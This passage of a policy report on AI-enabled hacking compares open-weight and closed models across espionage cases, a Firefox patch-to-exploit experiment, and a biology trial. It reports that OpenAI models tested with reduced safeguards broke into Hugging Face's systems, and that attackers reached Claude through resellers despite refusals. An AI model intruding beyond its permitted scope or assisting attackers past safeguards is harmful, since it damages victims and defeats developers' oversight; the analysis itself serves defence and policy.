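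Cornelißen (2026) reports in *ARTEX* that a Chinese espionage group used the ARTEX framework to target more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within eleven days. The security firm CrowdStrike, which calls the group Vapor Panda, confirmed that the group had been active inside nine of them. The group had been spying since 2021, and the framework probably helped it get into more places in less time without changing its mission. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) similarly describes several groups using the tool to speed up work they already did.

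### Which models the attackers used

The best-documented attacks used closed models at least as much as open-weight ones:

| Case | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Four hacking groups, May to August 2026 | Claude, the most used | DeepSeek |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | Unclear | DeepSeek |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's models | None known |

Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises CrowdStrike's findings. CrowdStrike could study the groups because they had left their systems open to anyone on the internet. One group compromised at least 15 organisations, mostly using Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against Argentine healthcare. Another broke into government targets in Brazil and Colombia, relying mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, which it reached through a Chinese reseller.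 The groups nearly always used older models and exploited ordinary security failings.

Vapor Panda used DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM", according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). Even the use of DeepSeek doesn't prove that publishing its weights helped the group, because customers can also pay DeepSeek to run its models for them, much as they would use a closed model. To blame the release of the weights, investigators would need to know that the group had run its own copy or rented one from an independent host.

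Cisco's security group Talos also found hackers using mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). But the sample favours that result. The logs came from hackers' machines running tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini (Biasini, *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, 2026). Hackers who used only a downloaded model were unlikely to appear in them.

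These cases count against the view that closing a model's weights keeps it away from criminals. They also cast doubt on the usual tests of safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety nonprofit SaferAI could not finish its benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused hacking tasks so consistently, while GLM-5.2 refused none. Yet real attackers got a great deal of work out of Claude models released both before and after Opus 4.7.

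A closed developer can respond to misuse of its models. Anthropic says it has used its analysis of such misuse to improve the filters that detect its highest-risk users. But people whom a closed developer shuts out can increasingly turn to open-weight models. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes a hacker with little expertise who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and argues that the same person could now do as well with Qwen 3.6 on a local machine. If so, better safeguards on closed models will prevent fewer routine attacks as open-weight models improve, though they will still matter for attacks that require a frontier model.

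Price may push attackers the same way. CrowdStrike found that the two less skilled groups still broke into "numerous organizations", and concluded that the main barrier to running more attacks was the budget for tokens, not engineering (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). In UK AISI's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. These figures are based on advertised prices, and attackers with stolen accounts may pay much less for Claude.

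### From security fix to working attack

The clearest evidence of what attackers could do with a downloadable model comes from an experiment. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Each attack would require only one click from the victim.

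Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can read a published fix before it goes out in an update. The fix shows roughly where the flaw is. This used to matter less because a skilled person needed a lot of time to turn that information into a reliable attack on a modern browser, and most users had the update by then. At a cost of $1,000, a criminal group could afford to try this with every release.

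Browser makers could send updates out sooner, or keep security fixes private until the update is ready. Keeping fixes private would give attackers the clue later, but it would also remove one of the advantages of open-source software, which is that outsiders can check the fixes. Neither measure would protect people who put off installing updates from an attacker who started work on the day the update came out.

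The experiment is especially relevant to open weights, because nobody could have monitored GLM-5.3 for this use or banned the user. But closed models had reached GLM-5.3's general level of hacking ability six to seven months earlier, so an attacker who had access to one and could get around its safeguards might have been able to do the same thing in the spring.

### The defence of Hugging Face

Defenders can use open-weight models too, as Hugging Face did after OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. According to the security company ThreatDown, OpenAI had been testing the models with reduced safeguards to measure their full capabilities, and has since said that such tests need stronger safeguards. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* reports that the models took more than 17,000 recorded actions over a single weekend.

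Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because its staff had to show an AI model the intruders' commands and attack code, and closed models' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers.

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concludes from this that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

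Delangue is right that a defence is easy to copy once someone has built it. One good software fix can protect every user of that software. But Papadatos's example is about the next step, when each organisation has to install the fix. A hospital may need to check that an update won't disrupt its medical equipment. Hugging Face is also far from typical, because it employs AI specialists and has the machines to run a large model at short notice. It used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct an attack, so the case is good evidence that open-weight models help investigators, but much weaker evidence that they can stop attacks in progress.

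The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. That fits Papadatos's view, at least in the short term.

### How a lag gives defenders time

Slow defenders benefit from the lag between closed and open-weight models, because those with early access to a closed model can fix flaws before attackers get an equally capable model without safeguards. UK AISI estimates this lag at four to seven months, which is roughly how long these defenders have to prepare.

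Whether the time is enough depends on three delays: how long defenders wait for access to the model, how long they take to find and fix the flaws, and how long users take to install the fixes. The three together have to be shorter than the lag. With a lag of five months, some invented defenders would fare as follows:

| Defender | Wait for access | Find and fix | Install | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
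| Browser maker with early access and automatic updates | 0 months | 2 months | ½ month | 2½ months |
| Hospital using software from a company with early access | 0 months | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| Bank with its own software and no early access | 3 months | 2 months | ½ month | 5½ months |

Only the browser maker finishes in time. The hospital installs updates too slowly, even though its supplier has early access. The bank works quickly but starts too late, much as European banks did with Mythos Preview.

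A British government trial suggests that finding and fixing security flaws can be cheap. Over one month, nine government organisations spent a total of £13,000 on tokens using AI models to look for flaws in their own systems. They fixed every critical flaw and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of them, critical or not, according to *When AI leaves the lab*. The £13,000 excludes staff time, which was probably the larger expense.

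Installing the fixes is harder. In May, the NCSC told organisations to get ready for a wave of them in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026). The wave has since arrived. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, said in early November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

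The Firefox experiment shows why a wave of fixes can be dangerous as well as useful. Each published fix gives attackers a clue to a flaw they might never have found, and they can now use an open-weight model to follow it up. Early access may therefore leave organisations that install fixes slowly worse off than if nobody had found the flaws, though it makes those that install them quickly safer than before.

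Defenders also have less time to prepare if attackers can use the closed model themselves. The groups that CrowdStrike studied had access to Claude, though mostly to older versions. Restricting the newest model to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, makes such access less likely but leaves out other defenders. ThreatDown says that criminals increasingly rent access to legitimate frontier models, and estimates that organisations have about six months before the next generation of AI-powered attacks becomes widely accessible. ThreatDown sells protection against such attacks, but its estimate is close to the lag that AISI measured.

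Another period of preparation may already have begun. On 1 December, the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, which had no deliberately planted flaw. It called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and urged organisations to expose less equipment to the internet and install fixes within hours (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026)). If open-weight models again follow four to seven months later, they could reach that level between April and July 2027. The NCSC's reassurance in November that attackers were exploiting nothing new might not hold for long after that.

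### Z.ai's two-week delay

Developers of open-weight models can give defenders more time by publishing the weights later. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks. The model came out about five months after Mythos Preview, so the delay gave defenders roughly a tenth more time to prepare. Two weeks is long enough for a browser maker to release an urgent update, but not for a hospital to install months of overdue updates.

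The two-week delay is modest evidence that an open developer will hold back a capable model for a time. It would be stronger evidence if such a delay were unusual, but Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service for at least twelve days before it published the weights. A company can also have commercial reasons to wait, since customers who want the model have to pay its developer in the meantime. Z.ai also published no safety framework for the earlier GLM-5.2, so outsiders had no stated level of danger at which it would have kept that model closed.

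A short delay works best when it has a purpose, such as letting software makers use the model to find flaws before everyone else can. Otherwise, it mostly postpones the same problem.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In biology, a controlled experiment is a better guide to the risk than waiting for an attack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The trial is more informative than a written test, because a model can answer questions about laboratory work very well without being able to help a beginner do it.

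The result counts against the simplest fear, that anyone with a chatbot can immediately do a biologist's work, but AI help may still have made a difference that the trial was too small to detect. For example, if half of the 153 people had AI help, and 16 of them succeeded compared with 8 of the others, the success rate would have doubled, but the difference would still fall short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The trial is therefore compatible with Amodei's estimate that models of that time might double or triple the likelihood of success in some areas. It is much harder to reconcile with a tenfold increase, unless hardly anyone succeeded without help.

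The age of the models is a bigger limitation. Open-weight models have since overtaken GPT-5, released in August 2025, on Epoch AI's general index. Anyone with enough computing power can now run a model that is generally more capable than those the novices had, without a developer monitoring its use. Greater general ability may not translate into better guidance for laboratory work, where a beginner's manual skill can matter as much as the instructions. But a trial of mid-2025 models cannot establish that late-2026 models would make no difference either.

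The trial also tested novices. People with a few years of training might get more out of a model, because they could recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one. They are much rarer than novices, but far more common than experts who could already do the work alone.

SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks and refused none of the potentially dangerous ones it was given. CAISI used different questions and saw some refusals. Both results concern what the model will answer, and only another laboratory trial could show how much those answers would help.
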